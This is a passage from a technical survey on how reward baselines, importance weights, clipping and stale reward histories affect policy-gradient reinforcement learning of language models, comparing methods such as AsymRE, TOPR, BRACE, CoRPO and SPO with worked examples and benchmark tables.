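Multiplying each update by the importance weight, π(y | x)/μ(y | x), turns an average under μ into an average under π. The baseline then cancels again, as long as μ can generate every response that π can. But a response's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so it can become very large. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the current policy, the weight is about 21,000.

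Implementations therefore often weight each token by its own ratio. Yao and colleagues point out that this biases the gradient. The bias comes from the reward term, which token-level ratios don't fully correct. The baseline adds no bias if the ratios are unclipped. Given any preceding text, weighting the next token by its ratio turns the baseline term's average under μ into its average under π, which is zero by the same proof as before.

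Another option is to cap the weight, but Le Roux and colleagues show that the baseline term then no longer cancels. With a cap of c, the baseline adds b times the sum of (π − cμ) ∇ log π over responses with π greater than cμ. Lowering the baseline therefore discourages the policy from making any response more than c times as likely as it was under μ, and raising it encourages this.

This table gives the average update in the example, where the true gradient is 0.48:

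| Baseline | No weights | Weights capped at 1 | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 12 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

PPO and GRPO use a different kind of clipping. When the advantage is positive, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds an upper limit, often 1.2. When the advantage is negative, it stops once the ratio falls below a lower limit, often 0.8. The baseline helps determine the sign of the advantage, and therefore which limit applies.

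Suppose the policy in the example now chooses A 65% of the time, so the ratios are 1.3 for A and 0.7 for B. With a baseline of 10, both responses are past their clipping limits and the update is zero. With a baseline of 8, B has a positive advantage and still contributes to the update. With a baseline of 12, A has a negative advantage and still contributes. The average update is −0.23 in both cases, which moves the policy back towards the policy that generated the data.

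With right-or-wrong rewards, a baseline between 0 and 1 can't flip the sign of the advantage in this way. But the baseline still generally doesn't cancel, because clipping removes some of the terms that would cancel the others.

In practice, clipping may matter more than importance weights. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school maths problems with deliberately old responses. With the usual clipping limits, removing the importance weights made almost no difference, while plain REINFORCE without clipping collapsed. Clipping therefore kept their runs stable, even though it breaks the baseline neutrality that the weights would restore.

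### When a low baseline helps

In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) studied continued training on old responses without importance weights. Their method, AsymRE, subtracts an adjustable baseline V from the reward r to get the advantage. The idea is that a policy can learn from another policy's successes, but has less to learn from failures it would rarely produce itself. Lowering V gives the successes more weight.

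Their theorem covers a policy with a separate adjustable score for each possible response, trained to convergence on data from a fixed μ. If V is below μ's expected reward, the policy settles on a mixture of responses that does at least as well as μ. Once V reaches μ's expected reward, the mixture usually collapses to a single response, which may not be the best one. In the example with rewards of 11 and 9 and a 50–50 behaviour policy, the trained policy chooses A 75% of the time with a baseline of 8, and always chooses A with any baseline from 9 to 10.

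Collapsing onto A is harmless there because A is the better response, but Yao and colleagues give an example where the policy collapses onto a suboptimal one. Three responses have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and μ chooses them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.58. With a baseline of 0.58, the second response is reinforced most because it appears most often in the data, and the policy converges to it. The new policy no longer produces the best response, so sampling fresh data from it can't bring that response back.

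Arnal and colleagues' theorem implies that the best response survives in this example only if the baseline is below 0.4. With a baseline of 0, the policy chooses that response 17% of the time after the first round, and repeatedly collecting new data and training on it would eventually make the response dominant. However, training with a very low baseline is slow because it mostly teaches the policy to imitate its own data.

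The direction of drift therefore matters for a historical baseline. The history is older than the responses in the batch, so the baseline tends to be below μ's expected reward when rewards are rising, which is the safer side, and above it when they are falling. A baseline shared across prompts is also too high on hard prompts, whatever the trend. These conclusions are inferred from the theorem, and the effect would be weaker in real runs, which replace their data long before the policy converges on it.

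Arnal and colleagues also ran experiments on simulated bandits, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with random rewards. They then trained 8-billion-parameter Llama and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models on reasoning tasks. They conclude that a conservatively low baseline is right for off-policy training. However, they chose the baseline deliberately in these experiments, whereas the error of a stale baseline depends on how rewards drift.

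### When a higher baseline helps

Le Roux and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a different update. They trained Llama 3 8B on responses it had generated before training, with a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. With plain REINFORCE and no baseline, the model improved at first and then collapsed, until most of its answers were degenerate. The objective increases without limit as the probability of an old wrong answer approaches zero. On-policy training avoids this because the model almost never samples a response whose probability is near zero.

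Their method, TOPR, keeps full weight on successes but multiplies each failure by its importance weight, capped at 1. As the policy stops producing a failure, that failure loses its influence. They then varied the baseline and measured the effective share of successes, meaning the fraction of the total weight that successes carry. For rewards of 0 and 1, a success rate p in the data and a baseline b, this is

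p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)b]

When b = p, the effective share is always 50%. On the grade-school maths benchmark GSM8K, accuracy was highest at an effective share of about 10–20%, for datasets with 10% and 50% successes alike. It fell markedly when the share exceeded 50%. With 0-or-1 rewards, the best shares correspond to baselines well above the mean reward, at about 0.8 to 0.9 for the dataset with a mean of 0.5 and about 0.3 to 0.5 for the one with a mean of 0.1.

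The disagreement with Arnal and colleagues most likely arises because TOPR caps the weight on failures. AsymRE relies on a low baseline to limit the influence of old failures, but TOPR's cap already limits it, so TOPR can learn more from them. A lagging baseline might therefore help one off-policy method and hurt another. With a success rate of 0.7 and a cumulative mean of 0.45, as in the running example, the effective share of successes is 74%, far from the range that worked best for TOPR. But Le Roux and colleagues tested constant baselines on fixed datasets, so their result doesn't show how much a drifting baseline would reduce performance.

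### Conditions for a consistent update

In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) study a weaker condition than an unbiased gradient. They call an update consistent if it leaves the best policy unchanged. They prove that without a KL penalty, a consistent update's weights at the best policy must be proportional to the full importance weights for every response in the data whose reward differs from the baseline.

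A KL penalty allows another solution. It subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from each reward, where π_ref is a frozen reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, all responses to a prompt have the same penalized reward, because the policy has raised the probability of better responses until the penalty offsets their higher reward. If the baseline equals this common value, every advantage is zero and the update stops, whichever policy generated the data. The mean penalized reward of a group of responses to the same prompt equals this value at the best policy.

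A historical baseline matches the penalized reward at the best policy only if the run records penalized rewards and those from before convergence no longer have much effect on the baseline. If the baseline is too high by e, every advantage at the best policy is −e and the update is e ∇KL(μ, π). A baseline that is too low (negative e) therefore pulls the best policy back towards the data. The argument also assumes that each action has a predictable result, which is true of adding a token to a text but not of calling a tool that returns random results.

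Cao and colleagues also show that lowering the baseline by a constant δ can be useful. Doing so adds δ times the gradient of supervised training on the data, so the policy imitates the data a little more. They prove that this implements pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning on fixed datasets that rewards should be assumed low where data are sparse. Under their conditions, the resulting policy does best against the most pessimistic reward model consistent with the data.

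With the shift, the guarantee requires data that cover only the policy used for comparison, rather than every candidate policy. The proof uses a shift of δ = (m − 1)/(2m√n) for n prompts with m responses each. For 10,000 prompts and eight responses per prompt, that is 0.0044, about a ninth of the 0.04 lag that even a well-tuned historical baseline has in the running example.

A stale baseline is therefore a poor substitute for the deliberate shift in the theory, which is the same for every prompt and shrinks as the dataset grows. The baseline's lag differs between prompts, depends on how fast rewards change, and has the wrong sign when rewards fall.

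### Comparing sign conventions

These papers write the same shift differently. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), which compares how various methods weight successes and failures, adds the shift to the baseline, whereas Cao and colleagues subtract it. In the table, r̄ is the mean reward.

| | Advantage as written | To lower the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Arnal and colleagues | r − V | decrease V |
| Yao and colleagues | r − (r̄ − β) | increase β |
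| Cao and colleagues | r − (r̄ − δ), with penalized rewards | increase δ |
| *Don't Let Gains FADE* | r − (r̄ + δ) | decrease δ |
| Le Roux and colleagues | r − c, with rewards of −1 and +1 | decrease c |

*Don't Let Gains FADE* says that Arnal and colleagues recommend a shift of δ = 0.01. Under the paper's sign convention, this shift would raise the baseline and give failures more weight. That contradicts Arnal and colleagues' argument, so the sign is probably a mistake.

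The effect of a baseline also depends on the reward scale. A baseline of c with rewards of −1 and +1 is equivalent to a baseline of (1 + c)/2 with rewards of 0 and 1, apart from a factor of 2 in the step size. Le Roux and colleagues use rewards of −1 and +1, so leaving out the baseline in their setup is the same as using a baseline of 0.5 with rewards of 0 and 1.

### Learned critics also go stale

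Using a critic doesn't avoid these problems in asynchronous training. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *BRACE* that a critic trained on responses from μ learns μ's expected reward, not the current policy's. They found that the gap between the two expected rewards is largest near the start of a response, where the policies have the most text left in which to diverge. Batch normalization removes the average gap but not its variation across prompts and positions.

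In a run on maths problems with responses about five policy versions old, the estimated gap in expected reward between the current policy and the older one that generated the responses reached 0.06 to 0.08 after step 170. Zhao and colleagues describe the resulting nonzero average advantage as a bias. By itself, this offset would cancel out of the expected gradient if the current policy had generated the responses, but here an older policy did.

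A critic can also cause a bias that a historical baseline cannot. Besides supplying the baseline, PPO's critic often helps estimate the reward that follows each token. An error in that estimate depends on the token the policy chose, so it biases the gradient even in on-policy training.

BRACE changes the critic's training target. It applies importance weights over the next 100 tokens and uses the response's actual reward beyond that, which avoids multiplying weights over the whole response. It scored best on 13 of 16 metrics, including the web-research benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, where it scored 0.269, against 0.245 for the best competing method and 0.206 for PPO.

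The evidence that a fresher critic caused these gains is weaker. On a search task, the distance between the critic's average prediction and the current policy's average reward was about 0.07 with BRACE and 0.08 to 0.10 with the other methods. On the maths task, the gap between the policies' expected rewards stayed near 0.02 with BRACE. But that measure doesn't include the critic's predictions, and it would also be small if the policy were changing more slowly.

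BRACE also did worse as responses got older. When Zhao and colleagues raised the limit on policy lag from 5 versions to 10, its score fell from 0.39 to 0.35, and it scored between 0.29 and 0.31 with limits from 15 to 50.

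## What does a baseline that is too low or too high do to learning?

A baseline that is too low makes the policy more likely to repeat the responses it has just sampled, and one that is too high makes it less likely to. This happens even in on-policy training, where the baseline does not change the average update, because each actual update is computed from only a few sampled responses, and the next responses are sampled from the changed policy. A historical baseline becomes too low when rewards rise and too high when they fall.

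### A two-response example

Suppose a policy chooses between response A, with a reward of 1, and response B, with a reward of 0.8. It has an adjustable score for each response, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Both responses start at 50%, so the expected reward V(x) is 0.9. The step size is 1.

If the policy samples B, the update changes B's score by (0.8 − b) × 0.5 and A's score by the same amount in the opposite direction, so B's score moves by 0.8 − b relative to A's. B's probability rises to 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69, with a baseline of 0 and falls to about 0.475 with a baseline of 0.9.

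If the policy samples A instead, B's probability falls to 0.27 with a baseline of 0 and to 0.475 with a baseline of 0.9. Averaged over the two possible samples, A's score rises by 0.1 relative to B's with either baseline. But with a baseline of 0, the worse response has the higher probability after the first step in half of all runs, and is then sampled more often in those runs. The first three samples are all B in 27% of runs with a baseline of 0 and in 11% of runs with a baseline that always equals V(x).

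B's advantage changes sign when the baseline drops below 0.8, an error of −0.1. A lag of 0.04, like that of the well-tuned averages in the running example, would only weaken the push against B, while the cumulative mean's lag of 0.25 would reverse it.

With right-or-wrong rewards, a low baseline reinforces correct answers more strongly and penalizes wrong ones less, though it can't flip the sign of an advantage. The policy may then converge on the first correct method it samples.

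### How baseline error adds noise

Write s for the gradient ∇ log π(y | x), known as the score function, and e for the baseline error. The average squared length of an update, its second moment, is

E[(r − b)²‖s‖²] = E[(r − V)²‖s‖²] + e² E[‖s‖²] − 2e Cov(r, ‖s‖²)

E is an average over responses, and the covariance is positive when better responses have longer gradients. If reward and squared gradient length are uncorrelated, the covariance is zero, and the baseline error increases the second moment by the error squared times the average squared gradient length. All of this increase is variance. At a success rate of 0.7, a lag of 0.25 adds about 30% to the second moment, while a lag of 0.04 adds less than 1%.

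If they are correlated, V(x) no longer minimizes the variance. The baseline that does is

b* = E[r‖s‖²] / E[‖s‖²]

This is an average reward that gives more weight to responses with longer gradients. Computing those gradients separately for every response takes a lot of computation. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the gradients of different tokens are roughly perpendicular and similar in size. The squared length of a response's gradient is then proportional to its number of tokens, so the paper uses a length-weighted mean of the group's rewards. If one correct response has 2,000 tokens and three wrong ones have 4,000 each, this baseline is 0.14 instead of 0.25. If token gradients within a response tend to point the same way, long responses should count for even more, and the baseline in this example would be even lower.

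*Don't Let Gains FADE* works out b* for right-or-wrong rewards. If failures have twice the average squared gradient length of successes and the success rate is 0.7, b* is 0.54. A cumulative mean lagging at 0.45 would then give a second moment about 7% lower than a baseline equal to V(x). Lag can therefore reduce variance when failed responses are long, as they often are in reasoning tasks. The possible gain is small, because at this ratio using V(x) instead of b* raises the second moment by at most 12.5% at any success rate.

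Hao and colleagues found correspondingly small gains in accuracy. After 500 steps or fewer, their method scored 68.5% on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem, against 68.0% for on-policy GRPO. On AIME 2025, the scores were 50.0% and 50.2%. The largest difference was in the chance of solving an AIME 2025 problem at least once in 16 attempts, which was 85.3% for their method and 81.3% for GRPO. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so the baseline may not explain all of these differences.

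Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, report a larger benefit from giving each token its own baseline. They estimate gradient lengths from the model's output probabilities, and groups of 4 responses matched the performance of groups of 32. For responses from an older policy, *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) shows that the minimum-variance baseline must also account for the importance weights. A response with a large weight and a long gradient contributes most to the noise, so it should count most in the baseline.

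### Equal noise, different learning

Variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, with its minimum at b*. Two baselines equally far above and below b* therefore give updates with the same average and variance, but they can lead to different policies.

The table shows B's probability after one more update in the two-response example, starting from a policy that already chooses B, the worse response, 69% of the time.

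| Baseline | After sampling B (69% of the time) | After sampling A (31% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| 0.86, equal to V(x) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 0.94, the minimum-variance baseline | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.88 | 0.53 | 0.88 |

Baselines of 0 and 1.88 give the same average change in the scores, with the same variance. With a baseline of 0, the more likely event strengthens the policy's preference for B, and the less likely event reverses it. With a baseline of 1.88, the more likely event weakens the preference. A policy that mostly samples a poor response therefore tends to keep sampling it when the baseline is low and to move away from it when the baseline is high.

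Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call these committal and non-committal behaviour. They studied both in a three-armed bandit with actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting policy chose the worst action about 88% of the time and the best less than 1% of the time. They trained it with natural policy gradient, which scales each step by its effect on the policy's probabilities. In this problem, the method divides the update to the sampled action's score by that action's probability, so sampling a rare action causes a very large update.

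Some of the 15 runs converged to the second-best action, worth 0.7, both with the minimum-variance baseline and with a baseline 0.5 below it. Every run converged to the best action when the baseline was 0.5 above the minimum-variance one. Every run also reached the best action with V(x) as the baseline, but slowly.

Chung and colleagues then proved that this can happen for any step size. In their bandit, natural policy gradient can settle on a worse action with the minimum-variance baseline, but it reaches the best action with probability 1 under another baseline that has higher variance. The minimum-variance baseline can fall below 0.7, and sampling the second-best action then makes that action more likely. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 always raises the best action's probability, whichever action the policy samples.

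The effect depends on the algorithm, and it was weaker with small steps and with a less lopsided starting policy. Chung and colleagues proved that, for ordinary policy gradient with two actions, the policy converges to the better action whatever the baseline, but it can spend a long time near the worse one first.

They also trained agents to find goals in a grid of four rooms. With natural policy gradient, lower baselines made entropy (the randomness of the policy's choices) fall faster, and the lowest left the agent unable to reach any goal. With ordinary policy gradient, equal errors above and below the minimum-variance baseline made little difference. When they scaled the errors to match the size of the advantages, higher baselines kept more entropy but earned less reward.

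### How quickly a policy commits

In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), Jincheng Mei and colleagues explain why V(x) works as a baseline. They suppose that the policy happens to sample the same action at every step, and ask how quickly the combined probability of all the other actions shrinks. If it shrinks like 1/t^κ after t steps, κ is the committal rate. For natural policy gradient with positive rewards and no baseline, the probability shrinks exponentially, so the committal rate is infinite, whereas with V(x) as the baseline the rate is 1.

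If the rate is above 1, the policy may never sample another action. For example, if the probability of the other actions at step t is 1/2ᵗ, the chance of never sampling one is ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, or about 29%. If the probability is 1/(t + 1), the chance is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × …, which goes to zero. A baseline of V(x) keeps the rate at 1 because V(x) approaches the repeated action's reward as the policy concentrates on that action, which shrinks the advantage towards zero.

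Mei and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient with this baseline converges to the best action, and that the expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. Lower variance can't explain the convergence, because the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline. They extended the result to problems with several states, but each state and action still had its own score, and the baseline was the exact expected reward. With noisy rewards, the proof also requires a step size that depends on quantities that wouldn't be known in a real run.

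They left estimated baselines as an open question, but the lag formulas for a sudden jump partly answer it for fixed rewards. Suppose the policy keeps sampling one action whose reward is D above the initial baseline. The advantages then add up to D/α with an exponential average, and their total is also finite with a sliding window. With a cumulative mean of n earlier rewards, the total after m more rewards is roughly Dn × log(1 + m/n), which grows without limit.

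If the updates from repeating one action have a finite total, the other actions keep some minimum probability, so the policy eventually samples one of them. A cumulative-mean baseline instead gives a committal rate of about ηDn, where η is the step size, D is the gap and n is the number of earlier rewards. With η = 0.01, D = 0.25 and n = 499, the rate is about 1.25, which is high enough for the policy to repeat a poor action forever. A baseline that forgets old rewards avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee that the policy will find the best action.

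### What changes in a language model

A language model's responses share parameters rather than each having a separate score. Each update averages over many samples, and the optimizer is usually a version of Adam rather than natural policy gradient. Training also stops long before a guarantee about behavior in the limit becomes useful. In one simulation by Mei and colleagues, the policy took about 8 million steps to switch from an action worth 0.95 to one worth 0.97.

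When an update makes a response less likely in the two-response example, all the lost probability goes to the other response. A language model also differs in having a vast number of alternatives, most of them worse than the response it sampled. *R³L* (2026) argues that when updates from failures dominate, the probability taken from common mistakes spreads over many other tokens and the model unlearns its structured behaviour. A high baseline that helps a three-armed bandit explore could therefore damage a language model.

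The baseline's effect also depends on the optimizer. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studies policies near a threshold where the reward suddenly drops to zero. With plain gradient steps and a low learning rate, a baseline made these drops much rarer. At ten times the learning rate, it did not prevent failed runs, and with adaptive step sizes it made much less difference. Language-model training normally uses adaptive step sizes, but they can also create a new way for the baseline to affect the policy.

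### Entropy and the optimizer

*Don't Let Gains FADE* tests the balance between successes and failures on coding, maths and software engineering tasks, with models of 7 to 35 billion parameters. One of its methods, AsymGRPO, starts from group-mean advantages and divides the negative ones by a constant δ. For a prompt with success rate p, this is equivalent to rescaling the update and using a baseline of p/(p + δ(1 − p)). At a success rate of 0.3, δ = 0.5 corresponds to a baseline 0.16 too high, and δ = 2 to one 0.12 too low.

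In the 7-billion-parameter runs, entropy collapsed when δ was above 1 and rose when δ was below 1. This matches the prediction from committal behaviour, but the paper attributes the effect to Adam, because in on-policy training changing δ rescales the expected update on each prompt without changing its direction.

Each update changes the scores of tokens that the policy did not sample. These scores rise when the advantages in a batch sum to a negative number and fall when the sum is positive. With plain gradient steps, the changes are negligible for rare tokens. But Adam rescales each parameter's step, so a tiny gradient that keeps the same sign produces a full-size step, and the scores of thousands of rare tokens can rise or fall together.

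The paper proves this for a simplified optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient, and simulations show the same effect with Adam for very rarely sampled tokens. The trained models are consistent with this explanation, since more than 99.9% of the vocabulary moved in the same direction along the main change to the output layer in runs biased towards failures.

If this explanation holds for historical baselines, entropy should fall when rewards are rising and increase when they are falling. When the baseline lags behind the mean reward, the advantages in a batch sum to roughly the gap between them times the number of responses. *Don't Let Gains FADE* makes a similar prediction for learned critics, but does not test it for critics or historical baselines. Subtracting the batch's mean advantage, as Xu and Ding do, should remove most of the effect. If the loss is summed over tokens, differences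 in response length can still leave an imbalance.

Entropy is also a poor guide to diversity, since outputs in the paper's runs were less diverse when entropy was higher. With δ = 0.5, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 60.5% of the problems in the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench v6 at least once in 100 attempts, compared to 62.5% with balanced advantages. An unstable model can choose more randomly without finding new ways to solve a problem.

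Numerical errors can also affect entropy. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), entropy appeared to collapse during DAPO training of Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, but rose rapidly after fixes to numerical precision. A change in entropy during a run is therefore weak evidence of a stale baseline unless a matched run with a fresh baseline behaves differently.

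### Deliberately high baselines

In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the baseline to stop training from reinforcing mistakes. They trained Qwen3-8B to judge which of two answers to a problem was correct, with rewards of 1 and 0.5 for right judgements and −1 and −2 for wrong ones. Under GRPO, a wrong judgement with a reward of −1 had an advantage of +0.125 in a group whose average reward was −1.125. In a representative early training batch, 18% of responses were failures with positive advantages.

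CoRPO's baseline is the group mean or 0, whichever is higher, so a wrong judgement always has a negative advantage. On hard prompts, 0 is far too high an estimate of V(x). The baseline was 0 for about 70% of samples early in training and about 20% by the end, and the group mean for the rest.

The table compares CoRPO and AsymGRPO with matching runs that used balanced advantages. Scores are average accuracy per attempt, in percent.

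| Model and training task | Evaluation | Group mean | Higher baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AsymGRPO, coding | Coding, LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.4 | 35.7 |
| | Coding, LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.6 | 53.4 |
| | Maths, AIME 2024 | 37.9 | 43.1 |
| | Maths, AIME 2025 | 24.6 | 26.6 |
| CoRPO, judging code | Judging code | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| | Judging maths | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| CoRPO, judging maths | Judging maths | 63.0 | 61.5 |
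| | Judging code | 47.0 | 47.2 |

The higher baseline did better in all four comparisons on a task the model had not trained on, but worse in three of the four on the training task. Garg and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting, since a high baseline makes the policy settle more slowly on whatever works on the training problems. But most of the differences are small, and the AIME scores are uncertain by about 3 to 5 points.

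CoRPO also learned more slowly at first. Halfway through training, the code-judging model trained with CoRPO got 75.6% of hard coding problems right at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 87.0% for GRPO. By the end, CoRPO scored 80.9% and GRPO 81.7%.

These results are more informative about falling rewards than rising ones because both methods raise the baseline. AsymGRPO would lower the baseline with δ above 1, but the benchmark tables in *Don't Let Gains FADE* include no such run.

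*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) reports a failed experiment that comes closer to the problem of a low baseline. The experiment used a separate sampler to find low-reward outputs, then trained the main model on them with the sampler's average reward as the baseline. Training reinforced outputs that were bad but still better than this average, and the model soon learned to produce them. A higher baseline helped. This was off-policy training, since the samples did not come from the main model, but the baseline resembled a stale one because it averaged rewards from a sampler that scored worse than the model being trained.

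### When large errors help

In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a baseline with large errors in both directions. They replace the group mean with a quantile, which is always 0 or 1 for right-or-wrong rewards. They set the quantile level K to 0.4, so the baseline is 0 on prompts that the policy solves at most 60% of the time and 1 on easier ones. The policy therefore learns only from successes on the harder prompts and only from failures on the easier ones.

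In a DAPO run on Qwen3-8B, entropy surged between steps 10 and 80, mostly because of responses with negative advantages. A quantile baseline kept entropy steadier and improved accuracy per attempt on competition maths, even though about 80% of responses had an advantage of zero. Accuracy can therefore improve with a baseline far from V(x) if the baseline's errors suit the difficulty of each prompt.

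Wu and colleagues' theoretical explanation for the steadier entropy is weaker than their experiment. Their formula for the expected change in entropy depends on the baseline because it omits part of the softmax gradient, the subtraction of the average advantage. When this is included, the baseline cancels out. The measured effect probably comes instead from sampling noise, the optimizer, clipping or slightly old responses.

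A constant baseline errs in the opposite direction, too high on hard prompts and too low on easy ones. *Don't Let Gains FADE* predicts that this would amplify entropy collapse, whereas a median baseline (the quantile baseline with K = 0.5) would correct itself. This is because the median baseline switches from reinforcing successes to penalizing failures as the policy gets better at a prompt, while a constant baseline keeps reinforcing successes on prompts the policy already solves.

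## What happens when each prompt keeps its own reward history?

Giving each prompt its own reward history removes the misfit between baseline and prompt, but noise and staleness remain, and both depend on how often training returns to the prompt. Several research teams have matched or beaten group baselines this way, mostly on maths problems. When they varied how quickly old rewards lose weight, the baseline that never discounted them did worst in every comparison.

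### How SPO updates a baseline

Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO), which Xu and Ding introduced in September 2025, generates one response per prompt. For each prompt it stores a number S for past successes and a number F for past failures, both of which fade over time. They are the parameters of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. The baseline is the mean of that distribution:

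b = S / (S + F)

Each visit to a prompt has three steps:

1. The policy generates a response, which earns a reward r of 1 or 0.
2. SPO computes the advantage, r − b, with the old baseline.
3. SPO multiplies S and F by a discount ρ, then adds r to S and 1 − r to F.

The discount depends on how far the policy has moved since it last answered the prompt:

ρ = 2^(−D/D_half)

D is the KL divergence between the two versions of the policy, and D_half is the divergence at which the formula would discard half of the old evidence. In SPO, Xu and Ding keep the discount ρ between 0.875 and 0.96, so even a complete change of policy removes only one eighth of the old evidence per visit. The discount varies with D only while D is between about 6% and 19% of D_half. Xu and Ding do not report D_half, so it is unclear how often ρ reached either limit in their run.

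Before training starts, the initial policy answers each prompt eight times. If three answers are correct, S = 3, F = 5 and the baseline is 0.375. Suppose the first response in training is correct, so its advantage is 0.625. The update then gives:

| | Strongest forgetting, ρ = 0.875 | Weakest forgetting, ρ = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| New S | 3 × 0.875 + 1 = 3.625 | 3 × 0.96 + 1 = 3.88 |
| New F | 5 × 0.875 = 4.375 | 5 × 0.96 = 4.80 |
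| New baseline | 0.453 | 0.447 |

Each update moves the baseline a fraction 1/(ρ(S + F) + 1) of the way toward the new reward, where S and F are the values before the update. SPO is therefore an exponential average whose update rate varies. The rate is 12.5% in the left column and 11.5% in the right one, so the two baselines barely differ after one visit but diverge later. If ρ stays constant, the rate settles at 1 − ρ, which is 12.5% with the strongest forgetting and 4% with the weakest. When the success rate climbs steadily, the baseline then lags behind it by 8 to 25 times the change between visits.

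The divergence D is also an unreliable measure of staleness. D can be large when the policy starts to phrase its solutions differently, even if its success rate stays the same. A change to the grader can make the baseline stale while D stays at zero.

### SPO against GRPO

Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B to solve maths problems with a Python interpreter, and tested it on five sets of competition problems. They report avg@32, the share of 32 responses that are correct, and maj@32, which counts a problem as solved if the most common of the 32 answers is correct.

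| Average over five benchmarks, in percent | Before training | GRPO | SPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| maj@32 | 57.1 | 60.4 | 63.8 |
| avg@32 | 48.1 | 55.7 | 56.0 |

SPO had higher maj@32 on all five benchmarks. On avg@32, which training maximizes, the methods were nearly equal, and GRPO was ahead on two. The two scores can differ because majority voting favors success spread evenly across problems. A model that solves each of two problems 55% of the time gets both right by majority vote. A model that always solves one and solves the other 10% of the time has the same average accuracy but usually gets only one right by majority vote.

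Something other than the baseline may have produced that spread. Both methods trained on 2,048 responses per step, but GRPO used 256 prompts with eight responses each, while SPO used 2,048 prompts with one each. SPO's prompt sampling and batch normalization also differed from GRPO's. Any of these differences could help a model improve on a wider range of problems.

SPO also needs extra responses for its initial estimates. Xu and Ding used the English part of DAPO's training set. The full set has about 17,400 problems, so answering each English problem eight times takes up to about 139,000 responses, the number generated in 68 training steps. Xu and Ding point out that later experiments with the same model and problems can reuse the estimates.

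The case for SPO's baseline rests more on the training signal, which varies less than raw rewards and loses nothing to degenerate groups. Xu and Ding also found that GRPO's advantages varied more than raw rewards when degenerate groups were excluded. That comparison is less fair, because the remaining groups come mostly from the prompts whose rewards vary most.

The theoretical comparison of the two methods includes the sampling noise in each baseline, which adds 12.5% to the variance for a group of eight, but it leaves out staleness. At a success rate of 90%, the variance of a reward is 0.09, so a baseline that lags the true success rate by 0.1 would add 0.1², or 0.01, which is 11%. A modest lag could therefore cancel most of the advantage that SPO gains from a less noisy baseline, though not the advantage it gains from avoiding degenerate groups.

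### Which ablations isolate staleness?

Xu and Ding ran three ablations with smaller batches of 256 responses and measured accuracy on AIME 25. SPO did best in each, but none isolates the effect of staleness.

One ablation removed the stored baseline but kept the batch normalization, so it compared a separate baseline for each prompt with a single, up-to-date baseline for all prompts. Accuracy dropped sharply with the single baseline, which shows the harm of using a baseline that doesn't fit each prompt.

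In another, they skipped the eight initial responses. Accuracy dipped early in training and later recovered, but never reached the full method's level. This is the closest of the three to a test of staleness, because the algorithm is otherwise the same and a bad starting value fades in the same way as the error after a sudden jump. Unlike the starting value here, though, a stale baseline was once accurate. The result suggests large baseline errors early in a run can do lasting harm.

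The remaining ablation replaced SPO with A*-PO, a 2025 method by Kianté Brantley and colleagues that computes its baseline once, before training. This baseline estimates the best value any policy could reach after subtracting a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so it is not an old estimate of V(x). The starting policy has no penalty, so the best value is at least as high as that policy's expected reward. The baseline therefore tends to be too high at first, and can become too low only if training raises the policy's expected reward above the estimate. A*-PO also fits the policy by least-squares regression instead of using a clipped policy gradient, so its lower accuracy could have several causes.

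A cleaner test would freeze SPO's baselines at their initial values, or vary the limits on ρ, while keeping everything else the same, but Xu and Ding did neither.

### Ageing rewards by policy version

SPO discounts a prompt's old evidence once per visit, however long the gap between visits. *SPO++* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies it by 0.875 for every new version of the policy, which makes a large difference when visits are rare. In its maths runs, a new version appeared after every 256 responses and the training set had 1,500 prompts, so each prompt came up about once every six versions and its old evidence lost more than half its weight between visits. Once the initial estimates had faded, the baseline was about as noisy as an average of three rewards. SPO's baseline is never noisier than an average of about 15 rewards once its update rate has settled.

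The full method learned faster than SPO on maths and on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text. With the smaller of two models on ALFWorld, reward averaged 0.72 over the run, compared with 0.53 for SPO. But the method also changes the clipping and the normalization, which may account for some of the gain.

In a ten-step ablation with three runs per variant, the new tracker and clipping together improved a combined learning score by 2.3 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect given the standard deviation of 9.7 between runs. The ablation was also a poor test of the tracker because, with 128 tasks and 128 responses per step, each task came up about once per policy version. Discounting by version was therefore almost the same as SPO's strongest discounting by visit.

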